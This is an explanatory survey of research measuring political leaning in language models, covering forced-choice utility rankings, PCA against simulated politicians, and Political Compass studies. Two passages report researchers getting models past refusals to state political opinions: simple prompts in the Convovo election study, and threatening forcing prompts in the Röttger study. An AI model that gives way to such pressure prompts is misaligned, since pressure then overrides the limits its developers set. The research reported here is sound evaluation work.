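# Political leaning in language-model utilities over policy outcomes

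## How political preferences are measured in language models

Political leaning in a language model is a tendency to favour the policies, people or arguments of one political side over those of another. Researchers began to measure it soon after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, at first mostly with questionnaires written for human voters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead had models choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and fitted a score to each outcome. They found that most of the models they tested ranked United States policies similarly. Researchers are interested in political leaning largely because language models reach so many people. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a small bias compounds when millions of students and readers encounter it.

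A language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece, using what it has learned from a very large body of writing about which pieces tend to follow others. A base model has only this training and continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model is trained further, often on people's ratings of its replies, to answer questions and carry out requests. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models, which are instruction-tuned, for most of their experiments, and their method requires replies in a fixed form.

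Every method converts some kind of output into a score, because nobody can read a political position directly from a language model's internals. The methods differ in the kind of output they use.

### From pairs of policies to a ranking

Utility elicitation starts with a list of policy outcomes, which are short descriptions of a policy being adopted. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 of them for the United States, in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration. One outcome is that the federal government abolishes the death penalty and gives states incentives to do the same. Phan and colleagues used 136 proposals in 18 categories.

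In a forced-choice question, the researcher shows the model two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, and permits only "A" or "B" as a reply. Mazeika and colleagues describe the options as observations about the world and ask which implied state of the world the model would prefer. Phan and colleagues ask which policy it would prefer the U.S. government to implement. Because the first wording presents a policy as news, the answer can depend on what the model already assumes to be true. In the NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes cancer has been cured and therefore puts little value on the observation that it has. They report little distortion of this kind in practice, though they did not make the models start from the same assumptions.

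The model answers each question ten times, then ten more times with the options swapped, which makes twenty answers per pair. Repeating the question is useful because each reply is partly random. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of a token with score u is proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), a study of attitudes to financial risk, gives this formula. If "A" scores 1.3 higher than "B" and no other token has a real chance, the model answers "A" about 79% of the time at temperature 1 and about 93% of the time at temperature 0.5. At a temperature close to zero, it would give the same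 letter every time, so the repeats would add no information. Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1.0. They also tried other settings on two OpenAI models, and the fitted utilities hardly changed (correlations above 0.99).

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives an estimate of a probability that the model has already computed. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from open-weight models, which anyone can inspect, and use repeated sampling only for proprietary ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of grafting beliefs from one version of a model onto another, also uses the probabilities of the possible answers. Sampling is less precise, as twenty draws from a true probability of 79% give an estimate with a standard error of about nine percentage points. That seems precise enough, since Mazeika and colleagues found that further repeats had minimal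 effect on the utilities.

The larger expense is the number of pairs. A list of 150 policies contains 11,175 of them, and twenty answers to each would take 223,500 questions. Some researchers pay the full price: for *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of 144 scenarios about schooling, the researchers collected all 10,296 pairs at ten repeats each. Mazeika and colleagues instead choose the pairs as they go:

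1. They begin with a random set of pairs in which every outcome meets two others, ask those questions, and fit provisional utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose provisional utilities lie closest together (the closest 10%) and whose outcomes have had the fewest comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
3. They draw up to 500 pairs that meet both conditions, loosening the two thresholds if too few qualify and filling any remaining places at random.
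4. They put these pairs to the model, refit the utilities, and return to the second step until the budget runs out.

The procedure favours close pairs because comparing a very popular policy with a very unpopular one has a predictable result and adds little information, while comparing two similarly ranked policies helps to order them. By default, the budget for N outcomes is 2N log₂ N pairs. For the general list of 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which ranges from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, this was 8,965 of 124,750 possible pairs. For 150 policies it would be about 2,170, roughly a fifth of the total. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure is more accurate than random selection with the same number of questions.

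The last step turns the answers into numbers. The Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s, gives each outcome x a bell curve of utility with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². One can picture a comparison as one draw from each of two curves, with the higher draw winning. If the draws are independent, the gap between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference of the two means and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The chance that x beats y is the chance that this gap exceeds zero:

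$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. Suppose policy x has a mean of 1.0, policy y has a mean of 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap between the means is 0.8 and the square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, so the formula predicts that the model will choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79% of the time. Larger variances move the prediction closer to 50%. If each variance were 2 and the means stayed the same, the prediction would be Φ(0.4), or about 66%.

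Fitting estimates the means and variances from the observed shares. A computer starts from rough values, compares the shares they predict with the observed ones, and adjusts the values until the error stops shrinking. Ordering the policies by their fitted means gives the model's policy ranking. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes a simpler version that holds every variance at 1 and fits only the means. In that version, means of 1.0 and 0.2 would predict a share of about 71% for the first option. Buchanan and Foster show that a model's token sampling corresponds exactly to a slightly different curve of random error, the Gumbel distribution, but the two curves give nearly the same predictions for a choice between two options.

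Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean while quadrupling every variance. In the example, this doubling and quadrupling makes the gap 1.6 and the square root 2, so the ratio is still 0.8. A utility of 1.0 in one model's ranking therefore cannot be compared with a utility of 1.0 in another's until both are on a common scale. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) handles this by standardising each set of utilities, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A utility here is a number that summarises choices, and using the term does not assume that the model wants anything.

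### Does one ranking describe the choices?

The fitting program returns utilities for any set of answers, even random ones. The utilities can describe the answers well only if the answers are mostly transitive, meaning that a model that picks x over y and y over z also tends to pick x over z. Researchers usually check this by measuring held-out accuracy. They fit the utilities to some of the pairs, then count how often the policy with the higher utility in each remaining pair is the one the model chose more often.

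Mazeika and colleagues draw these test pairs at random. The adaptive procedure favours closely matched pairs, which are the hardest to predict, so testing on those alone would make the fit look worse than it is. As a baseline, they fitted utilities to an artificial respondent that answers "A" or "B" by coin toss, and the accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, reached 92.0% on the general list of 500 outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and included policies as a separate subject. Accuracy on policies ranged from 88.9% to 95.8%, with an average of 92.1%. This was narrowly the lowest average among their four subjects; the others were lives saved by country, by religion and by animal species.

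These figures are high enough to rule out the idea that the answers are noise, but they are easier to reach than they sound. The measure counts only the winner of each pair, so an eleven-to-nine split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Many random pairs also match a policy near the top of the list with one near the bottom, and even a rough ranking will get those right. A single ranking can also predict choices with high accuracy and still miss some structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports patterns of choice that no single ranking with random noise could produce.

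### Favourite letters and refusals

Some models favour one answer letter when a choice is close. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that letter. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. In close choices, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Counting both orders together cancels this bias. If a model answers "A" ten times with the money first and ten times with the car first, each option gets ten votes and the pair is recorded as a 50–50 tie.

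When a model favours one letter regardless of the order of the options, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that averaging over the two orders improves held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. This is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence of indifference, because a strong bias towards one letter could also hide a slight preference. A model that slightly prefers one option could still answer "A" twenty times out of twenty.

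Buchanan and Foster found similar results in experiments with investment options. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, but the order of preference stayed fairly stable, and the instability affected actual choices only when the model was nearly indifferent between options. This suggests placing some trust in large gaps between policies in a ranking, but rather little in the exact order of adjacent ones.

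A model can also decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model of 2026, refused some of the policy questions, and Phan and colleagues recorded each refusal as 0.5 for each option. This keeps the pair in the data but treats refusal as indifference. A model that declined every question about abortion would appear to have no preference in any of those pairs, even if it expressed one in an essay. The adaptive procedure makes the problem worse because it directs later questions towards the most closely matched pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused those questions, and Phan and colleagues left it out of their results.

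### Principal components

Policy rankings of 150 numbers each are hard to compare by eye. Principal component analysis reduces each list to one or two numbers by finding the directions along which the lists differ most. The table gives invented utilities for three people and four policies.

| | Raise the minimum wage | Expand public health insurance | Cut the corporate tax | Keep summer time all year | Position on the first component |
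|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Cleo | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.6 |

In the first three columns, anyone who likes a higher minimum wage also likes public insurance and dislikes the tax cut to the same degree, so one number can summarize all three. It is the sum of the first two utilities minus the third, divided by √3 to keep the original scale. For Ana this gives 4.5/√3, or 2.6. This combination is the first principal component, and it accounts for 90% of the variation in the table. The second component is the disagreement about clocks, which separates Ben from the other two and accounts for the remaining 10%. A language model with utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and −1.0 on the first three policies would score 1.5, between Ben and Ana.

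The labels "left" and "right" come from a reader who sees who is at each end of the first component, not from the arithmetic. The sign is arbitrary, so Ana's number could just as well be negative. The direction of the component also depends on who is in the table. If all three people had agreed about wages, insurance and taxes, the first component would have reflected their views on the clocks.

In the published studies, most rows of the table represent politicians. Real politicians would not answer thousands of forced-choice questions, so Mazeika and colleagues simulated them. They told Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that it was a particular politician, such as Joe Biden, and then asked it the questions. They analysed the resulting rankings together with those of the language models under study, so the models' rankings also affected the axes. Phan and colleagues computed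 the axes from 38 simulated politicians and party platforms alone, and placed the language models on them afterwards. The first component accounted for 76.6% of the variation among the 38.

### Questionnaires, voting advice and written answers

Respondents to a political questionnaire react to one statement at a time. The Political Compass test, probably the best known, has 62 statements and four permitted answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. A fixed formula turns the answers into one economic and one social coordinate. To test a model, the researcher gives it each statement with the permitted answers and enters the reply in the form. The model has to take a stance on a statement someone else worded. It never has to give up one policy for another, as it would in a forced choice, and could in principle agree with every proposal on the list. The questionnaire's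 designers also decided in advance where the centre lies.

Voting advice applications also use statements, but compare the answers with those of political parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency for civic education runs before elections, presents 38 short theses on which the competing parties have already stated their positions. The user agrees, disagrees, stays neutral or skips, can give some theses double weight, and receives a percentage of agreement with each party. A researcher who has a model answer the theses gets a list of parties ranked by their agreement with the model. The model's task is much the same as in a questionnaire. Parties that people can vote for are a more concrete standard of comparison, but the comparison is specific to one country and one election.

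In another group of tests, the researcher requests a piece of writing instead of an opinion and has it graded for slant, now usually by another language model. Phan and colleagues built such a test from 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model must argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five forms of request, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. A judge model uses a list of 38 techniques, including selective hedging and loaded word choice, to rate on a three-point scale how far the answers in each pair differ in rhetoric and framing. It also rates the helpfulness of each answer separately, because a model could pass the first rating by being equally evasive about everything.

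This score measures unequal treatment but doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. To measure direction, the judge needs reference answers. When Phan and colleagues used such grading to train a model, they gave the judge two sample answers on each topic, one with a covert left-wing spin and one with a covert right-wing spin, and had it place the new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the samples and judged the answers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if its left-wing samples were milder than its right-wing ones, the midpoint of the scale would shift to the right.

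## The case that models share a left-of-centre ranking of policies

The strongest form of this view is that a capable language model has a stable ranking of policies, that the ranking is much the same whichever company built the model, and that it resembles an American Democrat's. Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, come closest to defending all of it. They argue that a model's political remarks reflect a coherent system of values that develops as models grow, rather than isolated biases repeated from training text, as is commonly thought. If they are right, models should show the same lean on almost any policy question, including models from companies that don't want to share it.

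The best-supported part of the case is that the models' preferences are coherent. On the general list of 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time in an average pair. Random answers would give 58.7%, because twenty of them rarely split evenly. Among the largest models, preferences over a random trio of outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) less than 1% of the time. These results make it hard to argue that there is no ranking to compare.

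### The 2025 political experiment

Mazeika and colleagues elicited a ranking of their 150 policy outcomes from each model. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 individual politicians and party averages.

Each simulation of a politician relies on a single sentence added to the prompt, yet the simulations separate allies from opponents. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both from the left of American politics, had a correlation of 0.98. Those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, the lowest of any pair. But Llama's training data end in December 2023, so the simulations cannot reflect positions that politicians adopted later. This clearly affects the simulation of Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who joined the Republicans in October 2024.

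In the joint analysis of models and politicians, the first principal component clearly separated the political left from the right. Most of the language models clustered tightly on the left, which Mazeika and colleagues considered consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers. One model that they had retrained to imitate a simulated citizens' assembly was visibly closer to the centre.

The cluster is striking because the models in the paper's main experiments come from developers that do not share a political outlook, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. But the 33 models provide fewer than 33 independent cases, because 14 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and 9 to Meta's Llama family. Models in the same family share much of their training, so one would expect them to rank policies similarly.

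### Similarity rises with scale

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other more, which they call utility convergence. They measured it on the general list of 500 outcomes, using cosine similarity. For two models with utilities u and v, this is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. In the previous section's invented table, Ana had utilities of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 for the three economic policies, and the language model had 1.0, 0.6 and −1.0. Their similarity is 3.9/(2.60 × 1.54), or about 0.98, but the model's position on the first component was 1.5 and Ana's was 2.6. Two rankings can therefore be almost identical by this measure even when one is much further from the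 centre.

The researchers sorted the models by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which they used as a stand-in for scale. Pairs of models were substantially more similar at higher accuracy. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in accuracy and measured how much the group's utilities for each outcome varied. This variation fell as accuracy rose. Both trends held across model families.

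Part of the rise in correlation would occur even if the models' underlying rankings stayed the same. Small models' fitted utilities are very noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. If r is the true correlation between two rankings, and a and b are the shares of variance in each that are not noise, the observed correlation is about r√(ab). With a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.32 if 40% of the variance in each ranking were signal, and 0.76 if 95% were. The upward trend is therefore weak evidence that small models have different values from large ones, and some small models may hardly have a ranking at all. The evidence that the largest models resemble each other is stronger.

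The convergence result also covers much more than politics. Almost any sensible respondent would rather see a new species discovered in the Amazon than an asteroid hit the Earth, and would rather receive $500,000 than $10. Two models could agree on hundreds of such comparisons and still disagree about taxes. Convergence makes a shared political ranking more plausible, but direct evidence for one has to come from how models rank policies.

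### What the models rank high and low

Some of that evidence comes from Zhou and Ackerman, who fitted rankings of 136 policies for seven models released in 2025 and 2026 and published the top and bottom three policies in each. Six companies built these models, and all but OpenAI are Chinese. The table gives the two extremes, and its numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Highest-ranked policy | Lowest-ranked policy |
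|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A $2 trillion Green New Deal for renewable energy (+2.02) | A nationwide ban on abortion at all stages (−2.65) |
| Kimi K2.5 | A $2 trillion Green New Deal for renewable energy (+2.02) | A nationwide ban on abortion at all stages (−2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | The Equality Act, against discrimination by sexual orientation and gender (+1.52) | A nationwide ban on abortion at all stages (−2.61) |
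| GLM-5.1 | No mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences, and legal tolerance of marijuana (+1.45) | A nationwide ban on abortion at all stages (−2.51) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | AI safety guidelines that require risk assessments (+1.67) | A nationwide ban on abortion at all stages (−2.51) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | A larger, fully refundable Child Tax Credit (+1.61) | A border wall and mass deportation (−2.71) |
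| Qwen3.6 Plus | A 25% increase in public education funding (+1.77) | A broader death penalty (−2.12) |

The lists behind this table overlap considerably. Five models rank the Child Tax Credit in their top three, and six rank a broader death penalty in their bottom three. An American reader would recognize a Democratic platform at the top and parts of a Republican one at the bottom. Even models built in Beijing and Hangzhou put an American spending plan for renewable energy first.

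Still, some of the entries are not obviously partisan. Both Qwen models have $20 billion for agricultural research in their top three. The bottom three for Kimi, MiMo and Qwen3.5 include a return of conscription, and Qwen3.5's also includes a ban on end-to-end encryption. Most of the policies at the bottom involve state coercion: prohibition, execution, deportation, conscription, surveillance. A general aversion to coercion would put a model on the left on abortion and immigration, but not necessarily on guns or business regulation.

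The seven models also agree more closely about the worst policy than about the best one, possibly because of which policies were on the list. A total ban on abortion is about as far as a government could go in restricting abortion, and a large spending programme is probably not an equally extreme left-wing policy. If the list included left-wing proposals as drastic as the abortion ban, such as abolishing private schools, the bottom of these rankings might look less one-sided. Zhou and Ackerman did not simulate any politicians, so their results show which policies the models favour but not how far left the models are.

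### The 2026 repetition

Phan and colleagues do give the models' positions. Their team overlaps with that of the 2025 paper, and they mainly wanted to retrain a model to treat both political sides alike. In an appendix, they repeated the political experiment to see whether this retraining had also changed the model's choice of policies. They reused the utilities of 38 simulated politicians and party platforms from the earlier work and placed the language models on axes fitted to those 38 alone. On the first axis, Democrats are on the negative side and Republicans are on the positive side.

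| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (simulated) | −11.6 | +2.1 |
| Joe Biden (simulated) | −9.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| Mitt Romney (simulated) | +9.5 | −2.6 |
| Donald Trump (simulated) | +9.7 | −0.4 |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene (simulated) | +10.6 | +1.9 |

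The simulated Biden and the simulated Trump are 19.1 units apart. GPT-5.5 is 7% of the way from Biden to Trump, Claude Opus 4.7 is 23%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 is 65%. Qwen3-14B is nearly indistinguishable from GPT-5.5, so three of the four models are on the Democratic side. But it would be odd to call the four models a cluster, because they span 11.1 units, more than half the distance between the two presidents.

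The second component has Ocasio-Cortez and Greene at its positive end and Biden and Romney at its negative end, so one might read it as separating outsiders from the establishment. All four language models fall on the same side as Biden and Romney. If all the models share a political trait, it may be an establishment leaning rather than a position on the left. However, this reading rests on a handful of names, and the second component can explain at most 23.4% of the variance among the politicians, since the first explains 76.6%.

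### What the new method does to the single cluster

In 2025, the researchers placed the models on axes calculated partly from the models' own data. Principal component analysis puts the origin at the average of everything in the table, so a large group of similar models moves the origin towards it. Suppose that twenty language models, all at 1.5 on the first component, joined Ana, Ben and Cleo from the invented table. The average of the 23 would be 1.3, so the models would appear only 0.2 from the origin, although they are 1.5 from the average of the three people. The axis can also change direction if the models resemble each other and differ from all the politicians in some respect.

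Phan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the axes before adding any models, so GPT-5.5 would have the same coordinates however many models they tested. However, the axes capture only disagreements among the 38 simulated entities, and two models with the same coordinates could differ widely over policies on which those entities agree. For the same reason, a coordinate near zero can come from moderate opinions or from a ranking organized around something other than party. The meaning of zero also depends on who is in the reference population.

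The wording of the question also changed, but the simulated politicians' stored answers presumably came from the older version. Counting Claude Opus 4.7's refusals as ties tends to pull its score towards the middle, so its true position could be further left than −5.0. Phan and colleagues also did not retest the older models on the new axis.

This last omission makes it impossible to say how much the field has spread out since 2025. The new models may really be more diverse, or a fixed axis might have shown more variety among the old ones too. But none of these changes can explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, because both models answered the same questions and were placed on the same axis. The claim that all leading models share one position is therefore false for the models of 2026, whether or not it was true in 2024. Most of them are, however, on the left of this particular scale.

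One weakness of the scale is that it puts the simulated Romney and the simulated Greene only 1.1 units apart on the first component, although the real politicians represented opposite wings of their party. They differ by 4.5 units on the second component. A language model that imitates people may exaggerate party and lose much of what else distinguishes them. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had three families of open-weight models answer as 3,268 real adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had themselves chosen between pairs of policies. In the main comparisons, the variance among the simulated people was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance among the real ones. The models reproduced the political divide much better than other differences. In the Chilean data, for example, Qwen3-32B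 reproduced 59% of the gap between left and right but only 6% of the total variance.

Famous politicians are probably easier to imitate than strangers described by a few traits, because the training text includes many of their speeches. Even so, a similar distortion in Llama's imitations would make the first component look more dominant than it is among real politicians, and would make members of the same party look closer together. The order of the models along the axis seems fairly safe from this problem, but statements such as "GPT-5.5 is almost as far left as Biden" are less reliable because they depend on how well Llama imitates Biden.

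### Repetitions with other tests and newer models

Other kinds of tests from the summer of 2026 mostly support a common lean. Antipov's *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes a political test that researchers gave dozens of times to 16 leading models. Fifteen landed on the left every time, and reordering or rewording the questions made little difference. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), a local radio report, describes a Washington Post test in which leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments on contentious questions. In both tests, the models reacted to statements and arguments and did not have to trade one policy against another.

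The sharpest counterexample to a shared left-of-centre ranking comes from the 2026 midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose a Republican in 92%. They agreed on fewer than 10% of the races.

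Convovo got those percentages through the interface for software developers, and the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same direct question. OpenAI objected that most users would never see such recommendations, but Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals. The models could also search the web, so the experiment measures a mixture of each model's own leaning and what it found online. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, while ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and the Associated Press. ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime. Voting for a candidate is also different from ranking policies, because the choice can depend on the candidates themselves. Grok was more willing to recommend a Democrat when the Republican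 faced a serious scandal.

The result is strong evidence against the view that models share a ranking, though. OpenAI's model behaves as the view predicts, but Grok does the opposite, and by a far wider margin than its mildly right-of-centre coordinate of +3.0 would suggest. Grok may have moved further right between versions 4.3 and 4.7, or a choice between only two parties may turn a small lean into a near-unanimous preference. If the second explanation is right, GPT-6.1 Sol's 97% exaggerates its position too.

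Repeating the policy experiment with the same newer models would help to tell these apart. The original laboratory's most recent rankings, in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, cover Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 and use the same kind of forced choice, but they rank people, companies and countries, not policies.

### Shared training data as the cause

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. Pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, uses a large part of the public web, which every developer draws on. They also note that large models tend to develop similar internal representations of facts, and suggest that the models' evaluations might converge in the same way. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

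Models that describe the world accurately will agree with each other because they are describing the same world, but it is not clear that anything comparable would make them agree on whether conscription is worse than a border wall. If their evaluations converge, the cause is more likely to be the particular people whose writing dominates the web, and training on a different body of text would then produce a different ranking.

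Research on non-political answers gives the hypothesis some support. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, reports that models converge on the same answers, and cites an earlier finding that larger models often give less diverse answers than smaller ones in the same family. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) investigates when in training this sameness begins. Fine-tuning a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a few example replies amplified a sameness that was already there, and base models that were prompted but not fine-tuned also favoured the same outputs. This suggests that the sameness begins in pre-training, but the researchers did not examine the training text, and their subjects were closer to poetry than to politics. The sameness was also weaker for some topics, such as nostalgia and hope, so it may not extend to healthcare.

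Models could also become similar without a common starting point because, as *The One-Word Census* notes, they increasingly train on web text written by other models. A Chinese model could have picked up its preference for the Green New Deal from American newspapers or from ChatGPT's answers.

Later training also matters. Phan and colleagues cite a comparison of 18 models by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which the preference for Biden over Trump was stronger after instruction tuning. They also cite David Rozado's finding that light fine-tuning can move a model to almost any point on the political spectrum, and an experiment by Suyash Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness made models lean left. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, none of which asked for a choice between policies. This moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, the same score as Claude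 Opus 4.7.

Grok 4.3's position is hard to explain by pre-training alone. Its developer presumably used much of the same public text as its rivals, but the model is 11 units away from GPT-5.5. Pre-training probably gives most models a similar starting point somewhere on the left, and they stay near it unless their developers move them away. The evidence for that starting point is thin, because Mazeika and colleagues worked mostly with chat models rather than base models.

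## The case that the measured lean depends on how the question is asked

Most studies that gave political questionnaires to language models reported a lean to the left. Critics object that the models' answers depend heavily on the questionnaire, the wording of the request and whether neutral replies are allowed, so a researcher who made other choices could have reported a different lean. If the critics are right about questionnaires, the same may be true of policy rankings.

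### Questionnaire studies from 2023 to 2026

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release, using the German Wahl-O-Mat, a similar Dutch tool and the Political Compass test. In Germany, its answers agreed most with the Greens (72.4%) and least with the Nationalists (38.2%). In the Netherlands, they also agreed most with the Greens (47%). The German Greens had won 14.8% of the vote in the 2021 elections, and the Dutch Greens 5.2%.

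Hartmann and colleagues then put the German theses to ChatGPT five more times: unchanged, in reverse order, with a different level of formality, negated, and translated. The Greens came first or tied for first every time. But their score fell from 72.4% to 65.8% on the unchanged repeat, so some of the movement between versions is noise.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, running each test ten times per model. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian rather than authoritarian on the social axis. Ten of the 11 tests put most models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the same models as centrists, and Rozado had no explanation for this.

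In the largest of the recent audits, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. On the compass, 25 of the 26 landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. GPT-5 scored −5.4 on the economic axis and −6.1 on the social one, and xAI's Grok 4 scored −0.4 and −5.8. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was also on the economic left but slightly on the authoritarian side.

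### How the Political Compass turns answers into coordinates

Each coordinate is a weighted sum. If aᵢ is the answer to statement i, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the points that each of the four possible answers earns on the two axes, then

$$x = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{62} w_i(a_i), \qquad y = y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{62} v_i(a_i)$$

x is the economic coordinate, y is the social one, and the constants x₀ and y₀ set the centre. The scoring is proprietary, so Sakhawat and colleagues used a program to enter every model's answers on the test's website and record the result. This method gives the same coordinates a human would get with the same answers, but it doesn't show which statements produced them.

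The test's statements are public, and some are poor survey questions. Few respondents of any politics would reject the one that says globalisation should serve humanity rather than the interests of multinational corporations, and another is about astrology. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Only a Little to the Left* that there is little documentation of how the test's makers developed the statements or whether they piloted them.

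The balance of the statements also affects the measured lean. On a plain reading, agreement is the left-wing answer to about nine of the 14 economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other five. If all 14 counted equally, a respondent who agreed with every one would score as left-wing, even after endorsing both "the freer the market, the freer the people" and Marx's principle of distribution according to need. On the social axis, agreement is more often the authoritarian answer, as with the statements on obedience, spanking and the death penalty. A habit of agreeing would therefore push a model to the left and towards authority. This could explain part of the economic result, but not why nearly all the models come out as libertarian.

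The social axis also probably doesn't measure what its name suggests. SapplyValues has separate scores for attitudes to state authority and for cultural progressivism. Across the 26 models, Sakhawat and colleagues found that the compass's social score had almost no correlation with the authority score (0.05) but a substantial one with the progressivism score (−0.64). A language model labelled "libertarian" may therefore just hold culturally progressive views, such as support for legal abortion and disapproval of spanking.

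### Forced answers, free answers and paraphrases

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these studies. The researchers found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four permitted answers. They argue that if a model would not take a side by default, the side it picks under pressure is weak evidence of its values.

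The researchers first showed ten models each statement and the four options without instructing them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the other gave one. The model that answered most often, an early version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for 75.8% of the statements. Of 100 unusable replies that the researchers read, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only six were plain refusals.

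Pressure got some models to answer but not others. One prompt warned that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't answer. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to at least 80.6% of the statements under every forcing prompt, while the two versions of GPT-4 gave almost none under any of them. Llama 2 answered when given simple instructions but stopped answering when the prompts included threats. Rankings of models by compass score from this period therefore partly reflect which models could be pressured into answering.

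Röttger and colleagues ran the paraphrase experiment on the two models that complied most. They worded the opening question in ten ways and changed nothing else. The table shows how much each model's answers differed between two of these versions.

| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | What is its "perspective"? | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How does it "perceive" the statement? | −6.0 | −3.5 |
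| GPT-3.5 | How does it "perceive" the statement? | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model moved about three units, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Still, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten versions.

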